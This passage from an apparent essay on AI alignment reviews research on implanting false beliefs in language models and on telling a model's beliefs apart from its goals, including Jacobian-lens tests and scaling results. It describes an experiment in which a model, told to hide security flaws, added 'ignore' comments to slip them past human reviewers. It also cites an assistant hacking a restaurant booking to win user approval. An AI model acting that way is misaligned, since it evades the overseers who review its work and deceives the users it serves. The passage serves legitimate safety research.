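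The usual explanation is that the program had the wrong goal, but it could also have had the right goal and a false belief that coins are always at the end of the level. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in training, and that the program will still run to the end after someone moves the coin out of sight. Placing the coin directly in its path would be more informative, since a program whose goal was to get coins should stop for one. But even if it ran past, it might have had the right goal and failed to recognise a coin in an unusual place. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with people, whose behaviour fits many combinations of wants and mistakes.

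*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of the world and a separate model of reward. If the world model is flawed, the system acts incompetently in new situations, and improving that model would help. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model could do harm, because the system would plan more competently for the wrong result.

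Experimenters can separate the effects of a system's beliefs from those of its goals by changing what it believes while keeping its goal the same, then observing whether its actions change. In a simple version of this test, Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, and implanted the false belief that human reviewers skip any code marked with an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes added such comments, so the implanted claim had affected how it pursued its goal. But when shown both the true and false accounts, the model recognised that the claim was false. Stating the claim in the prompt had a similar effect, so the model may have used the information without believing it.

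Sutradhar and Roger address this last possibility with a test of internal states. They wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt, so they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on invented documents about many different facts. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that followed the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 per cent to 86 per cent when the training covered 10,000 facts. The model might believe these new facts, or it might only have learned to follow the prompt without mentioning it.

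They therefore used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate states into the words those states make more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the lens's output while the model answered. When the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, these words appeared far more often than normal. A model trained on documents about one false fact showed no such increase for that fact, but still showed it for other false facts. The new model also processed false facts in the marked part of the prompt much as it processed true ones.

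This is better evidence of belief than the answers alone, but the absence of words like "false" doesn't show that a model would stand by the fact if challenged. When a user pushed back, the new model gave up its beliefs more easily than models trained on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger also make no claim about whether it believed statements about its own situation, such as whether it was in a test. They measured only whether those statements changed its behaviour.

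### Do more capable models hold fewer false beliefs?

Ren and colleagues' accuracy results support the view that capable systems correct their own mistakes, since larger models had fewer false beliefs about the benchmark questions. The blatant falsehoods support it too, because a model that has learned a lot of physics has many reasons to doubt an inverse cube law and can find some of them when asked to compare the two accounts.

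More capable models were no less susceptible to implanted facts. Wang and colleagues taught the most blatant falsehoods to three Claude models of increasing capability and found about the same degree of belief in each. Slocum and colleagues tried six facts in models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones believed them as strongly as the smaller ones or more so. Belief was especially strong in GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from small amounts of training data, which would help them learn false claims as well as true ones.

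Extra reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and told it to look for contradictions in what it knew. In one case, it noted that recipes commonly recommend baking cakes at 350°F, then settled on the implanted 450°F. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth when the implanted claim was blatantly false, but towards the falsehood when it was plausible.

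This makes sense if reasoning can use only what a model already knows. An inverse cube law conflicts with much of that knowledge, while very little of it depends on how many countries bid for a World Cup. Slocum and colleagues point out that developers haven't trained current models to question their firmest beliefs, so future training might improve this. Their experiments and those of Wang and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither group measured whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

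New evidence could do more than reasoning to correct an implanted belief. Wang and colleagues expect that an agent in regular contact with the outside world might gradually correct such a belief, though they say they haven't tested this thoroughly. An agent running a bakery would soon discover that its cakes were burning, but its work wouldn't test its beliefs about World Cup bids.

The implanted beliefs were also about facts, and Slocum and colleagues note that beliefs about values may behave differently. The objection to utility uncertainty concerns false beliefs about what people want, many of which would seem plausible to a model. In Dragan's example of the hacked restaurant booking, the false belief is that users want a table by any means. This belief fits the user's thumbs up and doesn't contradict the laws of physics, so it is probably closer to the World Cup bid than to inverse cube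 gravity. If beliefs about what people want behave like beliefs about facts, a more capable assistant wouldn't be much more likely to reject this one through reasoning.
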